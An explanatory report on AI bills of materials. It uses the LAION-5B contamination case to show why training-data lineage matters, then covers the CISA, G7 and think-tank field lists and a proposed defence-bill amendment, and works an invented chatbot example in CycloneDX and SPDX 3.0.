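# AI Bills of Materials: CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX 3.0 AI and Dataset Profiles

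## What an AI bill of materials is and what it is for

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The term "bill of materials" comes from manufacturing, where it means a list of a product's parts. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the practice to the First World War, when engineers itemised the components of weapons on their drawings.

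### The question an SBOM answers

Programmers write only part of the software they ship. The rest consists of libraries, which are code that other people maintain, and most libraries rely on further libraries. When someone announces a security flaw in a library, every firm that sells or runs software has to work out which of its products contain it. This was hard to do for Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. Zhang and colleagues put the number of software projects with this hidden dependency at more than 10 million. A firm could be exposed without having chosen Log4j, because another library it used depended on it.

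A firm that holds an SBOM for each product can find the answer by searching a database. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies base their standard of coverage on that search. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a recipient who does not find the flawed component in the list should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. A correct but partial list can confirm that a product contains Log4j but cannot rule it out. CISA therefore asks SBOM authors to list all components, including those inside other components, and to mark what they do not know or are withholding.

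### The same question about a dataset

In December 2023, firms that used AI image generators had to ask the same question about LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a web link to an image with a text description. The nonprofit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, a free index of the web. Training on such pairs adjusts an image generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it can produce an image that fits a description. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, on parts of LAION-5B.

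Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He matched its images against fingerprints of known material, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find new candidates for outside parties to verify. He found "many hundreds" of known instances. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, he reported 3,226 suspected instances in total, of which outside parties had validated 1,008.

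LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December. LAION (2023) said that it had filtered the data before release and that the dataset contains only links, not images. That is accurate, but it does little to help developers, who have to download the images to train on them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it.

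The size of the problem is still in some dispute. To produce Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned replacement, LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and two child protection organisations. LAION calls this an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and rejects higher estimates. But the lists covered only material those organisations already knew about, so the figure puts no limit on how much unreported material the dataset contained. For a firm, the exact count matters less than whether its models depend on the dataset at all.

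LAION urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete or clean it, but had no way to reach them all. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its spread when no central authority hosts the data. The appeal could help only people who knew they were users, and a firm that had bought an image tool from a supplier might be several steps away from the dataset.

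### The basic terms

The examples below come mostly from Stable Diffusion v1-5, a 2022 model whose weights are available on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* gives the model's licence, parts and training history.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A part of a system that people can identify and track separately | The 4.27 GB file of Stable Diffusion v1-5 weights |
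| Dependency | A relationship in which one component needs another in order to work | Stable Diffusion v1-5 needs the text encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 to process a prompt |
| Hash | A short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes | The SHA-256 hash of that weights file begins `6ce01616` |
| Package URL (purl) | A standard text identifier that names a component, its source and its version | `pkg:huggingface/stable-diffusion-v1-5/stable-diffusion-v1-5@451f4fe16113bff5a5d2269ed5ad43b0592e9a14` |
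| Licence | The terms on which people may use a component | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
| Lineage | The earlier models or datasets from which a model or dataset derives | v1-5 continues the training of v1-2, which continues that of v1-1 |
| Digital signature | A cryptographic mark that ties a document to its signer and exposes later changes | A supplier signs its AIBOM, and the buyer verifies the signature on receipt |

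Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* sets the order of the parts in a purl: the constant `pkg`, the type of source, the account, the name and, after an @ sign, the version. For models on Hugging Face, Package URL's *PURL Types* requires the version to be a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository. The commit in the table comes from Hugging Face's *v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, the page for a copy of the file whose uploader noted exactly where it came from. A purl records where somebody obtained a component, and a file hash lets the recipient check that they have the same file.

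The difference between dependency and lineage matters for AI. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs for its operation. The LAION-5B dataset is part of Stable Diffusion's lineage but is not a dependency, because the model would still run if every copy of the dataset were deleted. An inventory of running parts would therefore leave it out.

### Why a model strains the idea

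Leaving out the training data matters because a model's behaviour depends on it. In ordinary software the code determines what a program does, so a list of the code accounts for much of the program's behaviour. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the illegal images do not necessarily influence a model's output drastically, but they probably have some influence, and repeated copies of an image reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that SBOM standards for traditional software cannot meaningfully capture datasets, trained models or fine-tuned versions of them. They therefore extended an SBOM format to give datasets and models their own entries.

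The missing dataset entry has to come from the people who trained the model, because no one can recover it by inspecting the product. Analysis tools can produce an SBOM from a finished program, and CISA provides for SBOMs made that way. No tool can do this for a weights file, because training spreads the effect of each image across the numbers in it. The card on Hugging Face reports that the model had memorised some images that appeared more than once in the training data. But a reproduced image is evidence about that image alone, and a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the same data.

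Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Many such models are derived from others. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, merge several models by combining their weights, or compress one by storing its weights less precisely, and then publish the result under a new name.

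Stable Diffusion v1-5 shows how this affects a search. The company Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face account in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models, while Thiel was calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" in general. A community account on Hugging Face still offered the model, with a download count of 2.36 million. A firm that had recorded only Runway's page would now have a dead link.

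A hash identifies exact copies of a model file under any name. Hugging Face's *v1-5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* and *sd-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* are file pages from two unrelated accounts, and both list the same SHA-256 value, so the files are identical. But Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.ckpt*, the page for the model in an older file format, lists a different value. Compressing or fine-tuning the model would also change the hash, so a firm has to rely on recorded lineage to trace anything other than exact copies.

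Recorded lineage can be wrong. Hugging Face's page for *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a re-uploaded archive, lists v1-4 in its "base model" field. According to the model card, however, v1-4 and v1-5 both descend from v1-2. The mistake is harmless here because the two versions share that ancestor and were both trained on LAION data. With a different pair of models, it could lead an investigator to trace the wrong lineage.

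### What a firm needed on record

Suppose that in December 2023 a firm ran a design tool built on a model that a contractor had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion v1-5. To find out whether LAION-5B lay behind the tool, the firm needed four things on record:

1. The models in each product, with a purl and a hash for each.
2. The lineage of each model. Here it runs from the contractor's model to v1-5, then to v1-2 and v1-1.
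3. The training datasets of every model in that chain. For v1-1 these are "laion2B-en" and "laion-high-resolution"; v1-2 and v1-5 each add a further selection of LAION images.
4. The lineage of those datasets. The English-language collection laion2B-en is one of the parts that make up LAION-5B.

The fourth item is the most likely to be missing. In the training-data section of the card on Hugging Face, the developers list "LAION-2B (en) and subsets thereof". If somebody had copied that phrase into the firm's inventory, a search for "LAION-5B" would have returned nothing, and the firm would have wrongly cleared the product. The English part was no cleaner than the rest. Of the 1,129 matches LAION found with the list from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, 459 were in laion2B-en.

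With all four items, the firm would know that its model descended from LAION-5B, but not whether any illegal image was used in training. The developers had selected images by resolution, estimated aesthetic score and likelihood of a watermark, and any given image might have passed or failed. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that a spokesperson for Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B's development, also said the company had filtered the data before training. To check such a claim, a firm would need the filter settings and preferably the list of entries that passed the filters.

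The bill of materials would also need the download date. LAION-5B consists of links, and the image behind a link can change or disappear, so two developers who used the same list a year apart may have trained on different images. Identifying those images requires hashes of the images themselves, not just of the list. LAION had computed image hashes in early 2023 to guard against people replacing the linked images with harmful ones, and it later used them to check its entries against lists of known abuse material without opening any images.

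A developer who had kept the training data could then clean it by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting whatever the new version lacks. The comparison turns up tens of millions of mostly innocuous entries, which hides the few illegal ones from anyone looking for them. Cleaning the data doesn't change a model already trained on it. The model's owner has to decide whether to keep, replace or withdraw it, and the record shows which models require that decision.

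### How an AIBOM differs from a model card

Most of what the firm needed was already public in the model card, a document in which the publisher describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits for human readers. The v1-5 card names LAION-5B in a warning about adult material in its limitations section. A patient reader would find it there, but it would be missed by a program checking the dataset field of a thousand inventory entries.

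An AIBOM puts such facts into fixed fields with standard identifiers, so that software can search them across every product at once. Erfan and colleagues similarly say that model cards mainly document behaviour and intended use, while an AIBOM organises supply chain information in machine-readable form. An AIBOM can also cover a whole system, including the ordinary libraries around the model. In practice, model cards and AIBOMs overlap a little, because Hugging Face repositories hold some structured metadata, such as licence and base model, alongside the card's prose.

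The AIBOM draws on the model card in two ways. First, a working group designed the AI fields for one of the main formats after studying model cards and their dataset equivalent, datasheets for datasets, to help choose what to include, as Rajbahadur and colleagues describe. Second, tools now generate AIBOMs by copying information from a model's card and metadata into the matching fields. Anything the publisher left out of the card will also be missing from the AIBOM unless someone supplies it from elsewhere.

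Cards also change. For example, a Hugging Face user proposed deleting the lines that name "LAION-5B and subsets" as the training data from the card of a Stable Diffusion v2 model. Since the card and the weights are in the same repository, a purl with a commit hash identifies the version of both. An auditor can then look up the card's wording from when the firm adopted the model, provided the repository or a copy of its history survives.

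The two main AIBOM formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. The CycloneDX version is called an ML-BOM. SPDX added AI and Dataset profiles (optional sets of fields) in version 3.0. Whoever produces an AIBOM has to choose the fields, write the record in one of these formats, fill it in from cards, training logs and suppliers' answers, and check the result against the actual files. CISA and the G7 have issued guidance on which fields to choose.

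## Deciding what to record: CISA, the G7 and Congress

In July 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the first US list of minimum elements for ordinary software, the fields it said every software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. The seven fields were each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, plus the SBOM's author and a timestamp. NTIA asked only for top-level dependencies because the tools of 2021 could do little more. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the list on 29 July 2026. They kept the seven fields in some form, added ten, and extended coverage to components at every level.

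### How AI entered the guidance

In August 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring wrote in a post for CISA that AI is software, so SBOMs should capture AI models and "their dependencies, including data", as Friedman and Leiserson recount in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). A community group that met through CISA has since written up use cases for "SBOM for AI". Lai and Spring's principle does not specify which facts about a model or dataset an SBOM should record.

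The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group took up that question in a shared vision published in June 2025, which defined an SBOM for AI and outlined the categories of information it might hold. Its experts worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, including CISA, published the result with the European Commission as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Germany's agency, the BSI, led the work with its Italian counterpart and hosts a copy.

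CISA's general list of July 2026 also applies to AI software, but CISA added no AI fields to it and refers readers to the G7 list for those. A supplier who followed only the general list could leave out the training data, because CISA lets authors exclude files that are not code and its definition of a dependency doesn't cover training data, even though Lai and Spring had counted data among a model's dependencies. An AIBOM author therefore needs both lists, and the G7 group presents its elements as an addition to the general ones.

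### The seven G7 clusters

The group's published list has 50 elements in seven clusters, though Friedman and Leiserson give the total as 48. It includes all 17 of CISA's general fields, so about a third of the list will be familiar to anyone who already produces SBOMs.

| Cluster | Elements | Fields that matter most | What a recipient can do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, generation context, signature, dependency relationship | Judge who made the record and from what |
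| System | 9 | Components, data flow | Find every model and outside service in a product |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash value, description | Tell models apart and trace their ancestors |
| Datasets | 10 | Identifier, provenance, dependency relationship | Trace training data to its source |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Infrastructure software | Search for flawed libraries |
| Security | 4 | Vulnerability referencing | Look up known flaws |
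| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics | Compare resistance to attack |

The metadata cluster describes the record itself. The author field shows whether the model's developer or someone downstream wrote the record. A downstream author may only be able to repeat what the developer disclosed. Generation context shows what the author had to work from. The group's examples are "before build", "build" and "after build", where the build is the step that turns source code into a running program. None of these fits an entry copied from a model card, but the group also accepts more specific labels, so the author of such an entry can say where it came from.

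The group defines the dependency relationship more broadly than CISA does. Its definition covers a component that derives largely from another, as well as one that includes another. A firm can therefore use the relationship to record that a contractor's model derives from Stable Diffusion v1-5.

In the system cluster, the components field lists the models, databases and other tools in the product. The group's examples for the data flow field include the external services that a system uses. This field matters most for a product that sends prompts to another company's model over the internet, because without that entry the product might appear to contain no AI if it has no model file of its own.

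Most fields in the models cluster are CISA's ordinary component fields applied to models. The group asks for at least one identifier, such as a purl, and any others the author has. It puts lineage in the model description, together with capabilities and known limitations. A program cannot easily search free text, so the author should also record the parent model as a dependency relationship.

The two lists conflict over producers. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 group allows several for a model, such as the company that trained it and the company that fine-tuned it. An author can satisfy both by making separate entries for the original model and the fine-tuned one, each with its own producer, which also makes the lineage explicit.

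The datasets cluster adds the most to an ordinary SBOM. Provenance covers who created a dataset, where the material came from, and how it was collected, processed and labelled. An author can use the dependency relationship field to record that laion2B-en is part of LAION-5B. The cluster has no field for a dataset's version or date, although systems and models each have both. That gap matters most for a dataset of web links such as LAION-5B. There is also no dedicated field to show which model used which dataset, so in a product with several models, the author has to explain that in a description or express it through the file format.

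The other three clusters go beyond what a system contains. Infrastructure covers the software needed to deliver and run the system, and a link to a hardware bill of materials if one exists. Security covers protective measures, certifications, the producer's published security policy, and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities. The performance indicators include uptime and response time. These change from day to day while the components stay the same, so a bill of materials is a poor place for them.

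### The objection that the list sets no floor

Friedman and Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue that the G7 list is not a set of minimum elements, because the G7 group says its elements "are not mandatory", whereas NTIA listed what it deemed necessary for SBOMs to serve their purpose. They find some elements too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. NTIA based its list on input from a wide range of stakeholders, and they fault the G7 group for not doing the same. Friedman led SBOM work at NTIA and CISA, so he is partly defending a process he helped to run.

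The complaint that the list is voluntary is the weaker part of the case. CISA's general SBOM list creates no new requirements either, yet CISA calls it the baseline that an SBOM should meet. A buyer can make a voluntary list binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

But the vagueness does matter for enforcement, because a buyer can enforce only what it can check. The group's examples of "security controls" include encryption, physical controls, access rules, input filters and training against adversarial attacks. A supplier could fill in the field by naming two measures or forty. By contrast, a buyer can check a hash by computing the value and seeing whether it matches.

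The G7 group says it kept its approach modest because the technology and the member countries' laws are changing fast, and because some elements may already be legally required in one country but not in another. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation that covers training datasets and their provenance, but not an AIBOM as such. The group calls its list a "first step" and leaves implementation details out of scope.

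The group considered a field for how much autonomy an AI system has, which would help people judge the damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate element, partly because jurisdictions may address autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules.

These reasons explain why seven governments did not write a binding rule, but not why the list is so long. NTIA began with seven fields, and CISA added more once tools had improved, whereas the G7 group started with 50 and expects to refine them later.

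People who build AIBOM tools were more positive about the list, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats said it covered 80 to 90% of what is needed and provided a clear baseline where none had existed, though he thought it dealt poorly with what happens while a system runs. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also welcomed it, but doubted how easily organisations could implement it. Bardenstein's doubt is more telling than the praise, because both men have built AIBOM generators and may gain from any official list.

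### Twenty-one candidate fields

Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields as a starting point for a real minimum, to be combined with a full SBOM of the system's software. They sort candidate fields by whether a supplier could obtain and exchange the information consistently today.

| Subject | Obtainable now | Not yet consistently obtainable |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset (12 fields) | Name; version or date; location; integrity reference; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator | Origin; lineage; country of origin; processing history |
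| Model (9 fields) | Name; identifiers; version; supplier; origin; lineage; licence; integrity reference; supporting documentation | None |

An integrity reference is a hash or equivalent check. The supplier is whoever provided the component directly, while a model's origin is the organisation that first created, trained or published it. For Stable Diffusion v1-5, a firm might now record a community account on Hugging Face as the supplier and Runway as the origin.

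Some of the 17 fields in the "obtainable now" column are hard to fill in. Friedman and Leiserson concede that no common scheme exists for describing data sensitivity, that very large datasets are hard to hash, and that model lineage is hard to state precisely after developers have merged or extensively retrained models. A supplier can still usually write something useful in each of the 17. The four remaining fields are harder because they depend on facts from further back in the supply chain. A firm that licenses a dataset may not know how an earlier owner filtered it, and a dataset drawn from the whole web has no single country of origin.

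The G7 list is more than twice as long but omits some items on the shorter one. It has no dataset version or date, no country of origin, and no field for the direct supplier of a model or dataset. Friedman and Leiserson leave out security controls and intended uses until people agree on how to describe them.

Two of the four hard fields, dataset origin and dataset lineage, would have let a firm trace laion2B-en to LAION-5B. A minimum limited to what suppliers can easily provide would fail in the case that shows most clearly why an AIBOM is needed. Friedman and Leiserson therefore keep all four as candidates and ask suppliers to record any gap as a known unknown, which means explicitly marking the field as unknown or withheld instead of leaving it out. They expect gaps to be common, since many large developers treat training data as a trade secret.

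NTIA had already included known unknowns in its 2021 list, but organisations found the idea ambiguous. CISA now asks SBOM authors to say whether they do not know the information or are withholding it. Authors should also give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data.

### From guidance to contracts

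Friedman and Leiserson do not want governments to require AIBOMs immediately. They argue that if each agency or customer defined the contents for itself, suppliers would have to rework the same data for every buyer and would probably resist AIBOMs altogether. They propose starting with a contract clause that requires a supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system. The inventory must let the supplier quickly assess whether a newly discovered problem affects the product.

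The supplier would not have to hand over the inventory. Contracts already contain similar duties. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires firms to keep an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. The two authors acknowledge that the buyer would have to take the supplier's word that the records exist and are adequate. They suggest contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification as partial remedies.

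Meanwhile, a working group of developers, buyers, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum elements. The authors' model legislation gives an official 540 days to finalise the list and another 180 days to have the procurement rules changed to require AIBOMs that follow it. The official would have to "consider" the 21 fields but could change them, because the authors advise against fixing fields in law while the technology is changing.

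A much stricter proposal reached Congress in the same month. Representative Bynum's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have added an AIBOM requirement to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It would have barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor had first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have had to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

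Bynum's text contains 20 of the 21 candidate fields, in the same order within each group, and omits only the supporting model documentation. It also repeats much of the think tank's wording on newly identified vulnerabilities, so the two texts very probably share a source. But Bynum wrote the fields into the law itself, which Friedman and Leiserson had advised against, and added many more. Contractors would have had to describe what each AI agent can read, write and execute, who changed which component and why, and which processors and cloud regions the system runs on.

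The amendment has no provision for known unknowns. A contractor whose product relied on a commercial model would have had to state the origin, lineage and processing history of the training data, even if the model's developer would not disclose them. Read literally, the rule could have barred the Pentagon from buying products built on many leading models. The 48-hour deadline would also be hard to meet for datasets. Software tools can regenerate a list of libraries in that time, but questions about a dataset have to go to the people who assembled it.

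The House almost certainly never voted on the proposal. The House Rules Committee limited substantive floor amendments to those printed in its report. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the floor amendments, omitting only No. 43, and none of those listed is from Bynum or about bills of materials. The House adopted some milder measures by voice vote, including voluntary guidance to help AI contractors guard against insider threats and an inventory of the older semiconductors that major weapon programmes depend on.

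*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions of the bill in mid-October. The full House had passed its version by then, while the Senate's was still the text its Armed Services Committee had approved. Bynum's requirement is still a proposal, so contractors do not have to follow it.

### A short list or a long one

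Without a binding rule, whoever writes an AIBOM has to choose between a short list of fields they can fill reliably and a long list with many fields marked as unknown. Friedman and Leiserson suggest judging a specification by whether the supplier can get the information, whether it helps anyone respond to a threat, and whether different suppliers would record it the same way. These criteria also work for single fields.

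The table applies six fields to the design tool built on Stable Diffusion v1-5 and to a hypothetical tool that sends its prompts to a closed commercial model whose developer discloses little.

| Field | Tool built on Stable Diffusion v1-5 | Tool that calls a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | SHA-256 beginning `6ce01616` for the original weights, plus a hash of the contractor's version | Unknown; the firm never receives the file |
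| Model lineage | Contractor's model, from v1-5, from v1-2, from v1-1 | Unknown; developer declined to answer |
| Dataset name | laion2B-en, laion-high-resolution and later selections | Unknown; developer declined to answer |
| Dataset lineage | LAION-5B | Unknown; developer declined to answer |
| Country of origin of the data | Many; collected from the web | Unknown |
| Security controls | Link to the contractor's documentation | Link to the developer's documentation |

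For the Stable Diffusion tool, a short list of only the first three fields would be a mistake, because the fourth takes a minute to fill in and is the only one that a search for "LAION-5B" would find.

For the closed model, most fields on the long list are unknown, but recording them as unknown helps the firm when it searches its inventory. Suppose it searches for a dataset that someone has just found to be contaminated. If the bill of materials left out unknown fields, the closed product would look the same as one that does not use the dataset. With those fields marked unknown, the firm can sort its products into those that use the dataset, those that do not, and those whose suppliers it needs to question.

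Under CISA's distinction, the firm has to write "unknown" for the closed model's training data, because it is not withholding anything itself. Only the model's developer could truthfully write "withheld". The firm can preserve that difference by noting that the developer declined to answer, so that a later reader knows the information probably exists and a large customer might be able to obtain it.

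The last two rows show where adding fields stops being worth the effort. Country of origin is hard to establish for web data, and an entry of "many" doesn't help anyone respond to a threat, although a defence buyer may still insist on the field. Suppliers describe security controls so differently that software cannot compare them, so a link to the documentation is enough. A practical record would contain the 17 obtainable fields and the full SBOM, and always include dataset origin, lineage and processing history, with each gap marked and explained. The record's author can add the remaining G7 elements when a customer asks for them.

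## Writing the record in CycloneDX or SPDX

An invented example shows how the two formats handle the same facts. Northgate, a delivery firm, runs a support chatbot and has to send a corporate customer an AIBOM that covers the following:

- The chatbot, version 3.0, runs a model called northgate-support 1.2.
- Northgate made the model by fine-tuning Meadow-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Meadow Labs.
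- It fine-tuned the model on a private dataset of support tickets from 2025, which contain customers' names and addresses.
- It tested the model on HelpdeskQA, a public dataset of customer questions, and the model answered 87% correctly.
- Fine-tuning used 120 kWh of electricity.
- Meadow Labs has not disclosed what it trained Meadow-8B on.

Northgate can write either format in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs each field name with a value. The fragments below omit many fields and shorten the hash.

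### How CycloneDX came to cover AI

CycloneDX dates from 2017, and version 1.5, which OWASP released in June 2023, was the first to cover AI. CycloneDX's *Releases* lists the ML-BOM among that version's additions, along with "formulation", a section for recording how a component was built or, for a model, how it was trained.

Version 1.6 followed in April 2024. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.6 released*, it added energy use and carbon emissions to the model card. It also added a way to record claims that a product meets a security standard, and the evidence for them.

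Version 1.7, from October 2025, added little that is specific to AI. But OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 released* describes citations, which suit AIBOMs well because they record who or what supplied a piece of information. Northgate could cite Meadow Labs' model card for facts about the base model and its own training logs for the rest.

Ecma International, a standards body, adopted CycloneDX 1.6 as the first edition of its standard ECMA-424 in June 2024 and CycloneDX 1.7 as the second edition in December 2025. A contract that requires "ECMA-424" should name the edition, because only the second supports citations.

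### The chatbot in CycloneDX

CycloneDX describes a product as a set of components, each with a type. The chatbot is an `application`, a model is a `machine-learning-model`, and a dataset is `data`. Northgate's entry for its model might begin like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "support-model",
  "name": "northgate-support",
  "version": "1.2",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4b1f..." }
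  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Meadow-8B",
        "publisher": "Meadow Labs"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Other parts of the file use the `bom-ref` label to refer to this entry. The `pedigree` field records the model's lineage. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends using it for compressed, converted and pruned models as well as fine-tuned ones. Each ancestor is a full component entry, so it can have its own purl, hash and ancestors. CycloneDX's published example of a text-to-speech model also links the ancestor to a separate bill of materials, so the author doesn't have to copy everything into one file.

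The same model entry can contain a `modelCard` object, which OWASP recommends for every model and forbids for any other type of component. It has three main parts:

- `modelParameters` covers the task, the learning approach, the architecture, the datasets, and the kinds of input and output.
- `quantitativeAnalysis` covers test results, with confidence intervals and charts if the author has them.
- `considerations` covers intended users and uses, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, ethical risks, fairness and environmental effects.

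Northgate's would include these lines:

```json
"modelCard": {
  "modelParameters": {
    "task": "text-generation",
    "datasets": [
      { "ref": "tickets-2025" },
      { "ref": "helpdesk-qa" }
    ]
  },
  "quantitativeAnalysis": {
    "performanceMetrics": [
      { "type": "HelpdeskQA accuracy", "value": "0.87" }
    ]
  },
  "considerations": {
    "technicalLimitations": ["Unreliable on customs rules"]
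  }
}
```

Each `ref` points to a dataset with its own component entry. An author can instead describe a dataset inside the model card, which is convenient for a filtered slice of data that has no separate identity. OWASP prefers separate entries for most security and compliance purposes, because a separate entry can record the dataset's own origin and lineage. The private dataset's entry looks like this:

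```json
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "tickets-2025",
  "name": "Support tickets 2025",
  "data": [
    {
      "type": "dataset",
      "classification": "private",
      "sensitiveData": ["customer names", "addresses"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A separate `dependencies` list records what each component needs in order to run:

```json
"dependencies": [
  { "ref": "chatbot", "dependsOn": ["support-model"] }
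]
```

Meadow-8B is not on this list, because the fine-tuned model has its own complete set of weights. If Northgate had trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model, it would have to list Meadow-8B as a dependency as well as an ancestor.

CycloneDX's model card fields are becoming outdated. Their designers drew heavily on a Google toolkit for TensorFlow that Google has since archived, and OWASP plans significant improvements. CycloneDX currently has no dedicated fields for facts such as a model's context length or number of layers. OWASP recommends recording them as `properties`, which are name-value pairs, and reserves a set of standard names for AI.

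### The chatbot in SPDX 3.0

An SPDX 3.0 file is a list of elements, some of which are relationships between other elements. Models belong to the class `AIPackage` and datasets to the class `DatasetPackage`. Both classes extend the class for ordinary software packages and inherit its fields, such as name, version and purl. The field names below follow the draft international standard for SPDX 3.0, which ISO (2026) circulated for a vote.

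```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:support-model",
  "creationInfo": "_:creation",
  "name": "northgate-support",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:northgate",
  "releaseTime": "2026-10-01T00:00:00Z",
  "software_packageVersion": "1.2",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_downloadLocation": "urn:example:store:support-1.2"
}
```

The prefixes `ai_` and `software_` show which profile defines a field. The fragment contains every field the standard requires for a model. The required fields for a dataset are slightly different.

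| | AI package | Dataset package |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory for both | Identifier, creation details, name, release time, download location, primary purpose | The same |
| Also mandatory | Supplier, version | Originator, build time, dataset type |
| Main optional fields | Type of model, training information, hyperparameters, metrics, limitations, energy use, safety risk, autonomy | Collection process, preprocessing, size, known bias, intended use, confidentiality, sensitive personal information, availability |

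For a dataset of web links, the build time field could hold the download date, which has no field in the G7 list. The availability field has the value `scrapingScript` for datasets that contain only links, such as LAION-5B. Private data fits less well because a download location is mandatory even when outsiders cannot download anything. Northgate can enter an internal address.

Relationships hold the information that CycloneDX puts in `pedigree`, `datasets` and `dependencies`. The one for the private dataset is as follows, without its identifier and creation details:

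```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:support-model",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": ["urn:example:tickets-2025"],
  "completeness": "complete"
}
```

The main relationships in Northgate's file are:

| From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | `dependsOn` | northgate-support |
| northgate-support | `descendantOf` | Meadow-8B |
| northgate-support | `trainedOn` | Support tickets 2025 |
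| northgate-support | `testedOn` | HelpdeskQA |
| Meadow-8B | `trainedOn` | `NoAssertionElement` |

Northgate uses the `completeness` field to mark its list of fine-tuning data as complete, which tells the customer that it used no other dataset at that stage. The customer can then rule out, as well as confirm, that Northgate used a contaminated dataset for fine-tuning. CycloneDX has a similar feature, `compositions`, but it covers parts and dependencies, not training data.

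The last row of the table marks Meadow-8B's training data as a known unknown without giving the reason it is missing. ISO's definition of the equivalent value for licences allows "no assertion" when the author looked and could not tell, never looked, or chose not to answer. Northgate should therefore add a comment that Meadow Labs declined to answer. In CycloneDX, Northgate could give Meadow-8B a dataset entry named "Undisclosed by Meadow Labs". A person would understand that, but a program might count it as a real dataset.

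SPDX also requires two licence relationships for every model and dataset. One gives the licence the publisher declares, and the other gives the licence that the person writing the record concludes actually applies. These can differ, for example when a developer publishes a fine-tuned model under a permissive licence although the base model's terms are stricter.

### How the SPDX profiles were built and tested

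Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how a working group in the SPDX community developed the two profiles. The group formed in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had met 82 times, though only 20 of the 92 participants had attended more than six meetings. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept those that were relevant, that it could represent, and that members agreed were necessary. It then released two drafts for public comment over about a year and accepted 16 of the 20 changes proposed to the AI parts. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024.

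The result has 20 model fields, five of them mandatory, and 18 dataset fields, six of them mandatory. The paper gives a total of 36, but the two counts add up to 38, or 35 if the three shared fields are counted only once.

The team checked the fields in four ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Laws and standards | Fields for 13 of 14 items that the EU AI Act requires for registering or testing high-risk systems; more than 90% coverage overall |
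| Published studies of industry needs | Fields for all 46 requirements drawn from eight studies |
| Interviews with ten practitioners outside the group | Fields for everything they asked for except configuration and deployment |
| Trial at a large multinational software company | Fields for every item on its ethics and legal checklists, and for 60% of the fields in its model cards |

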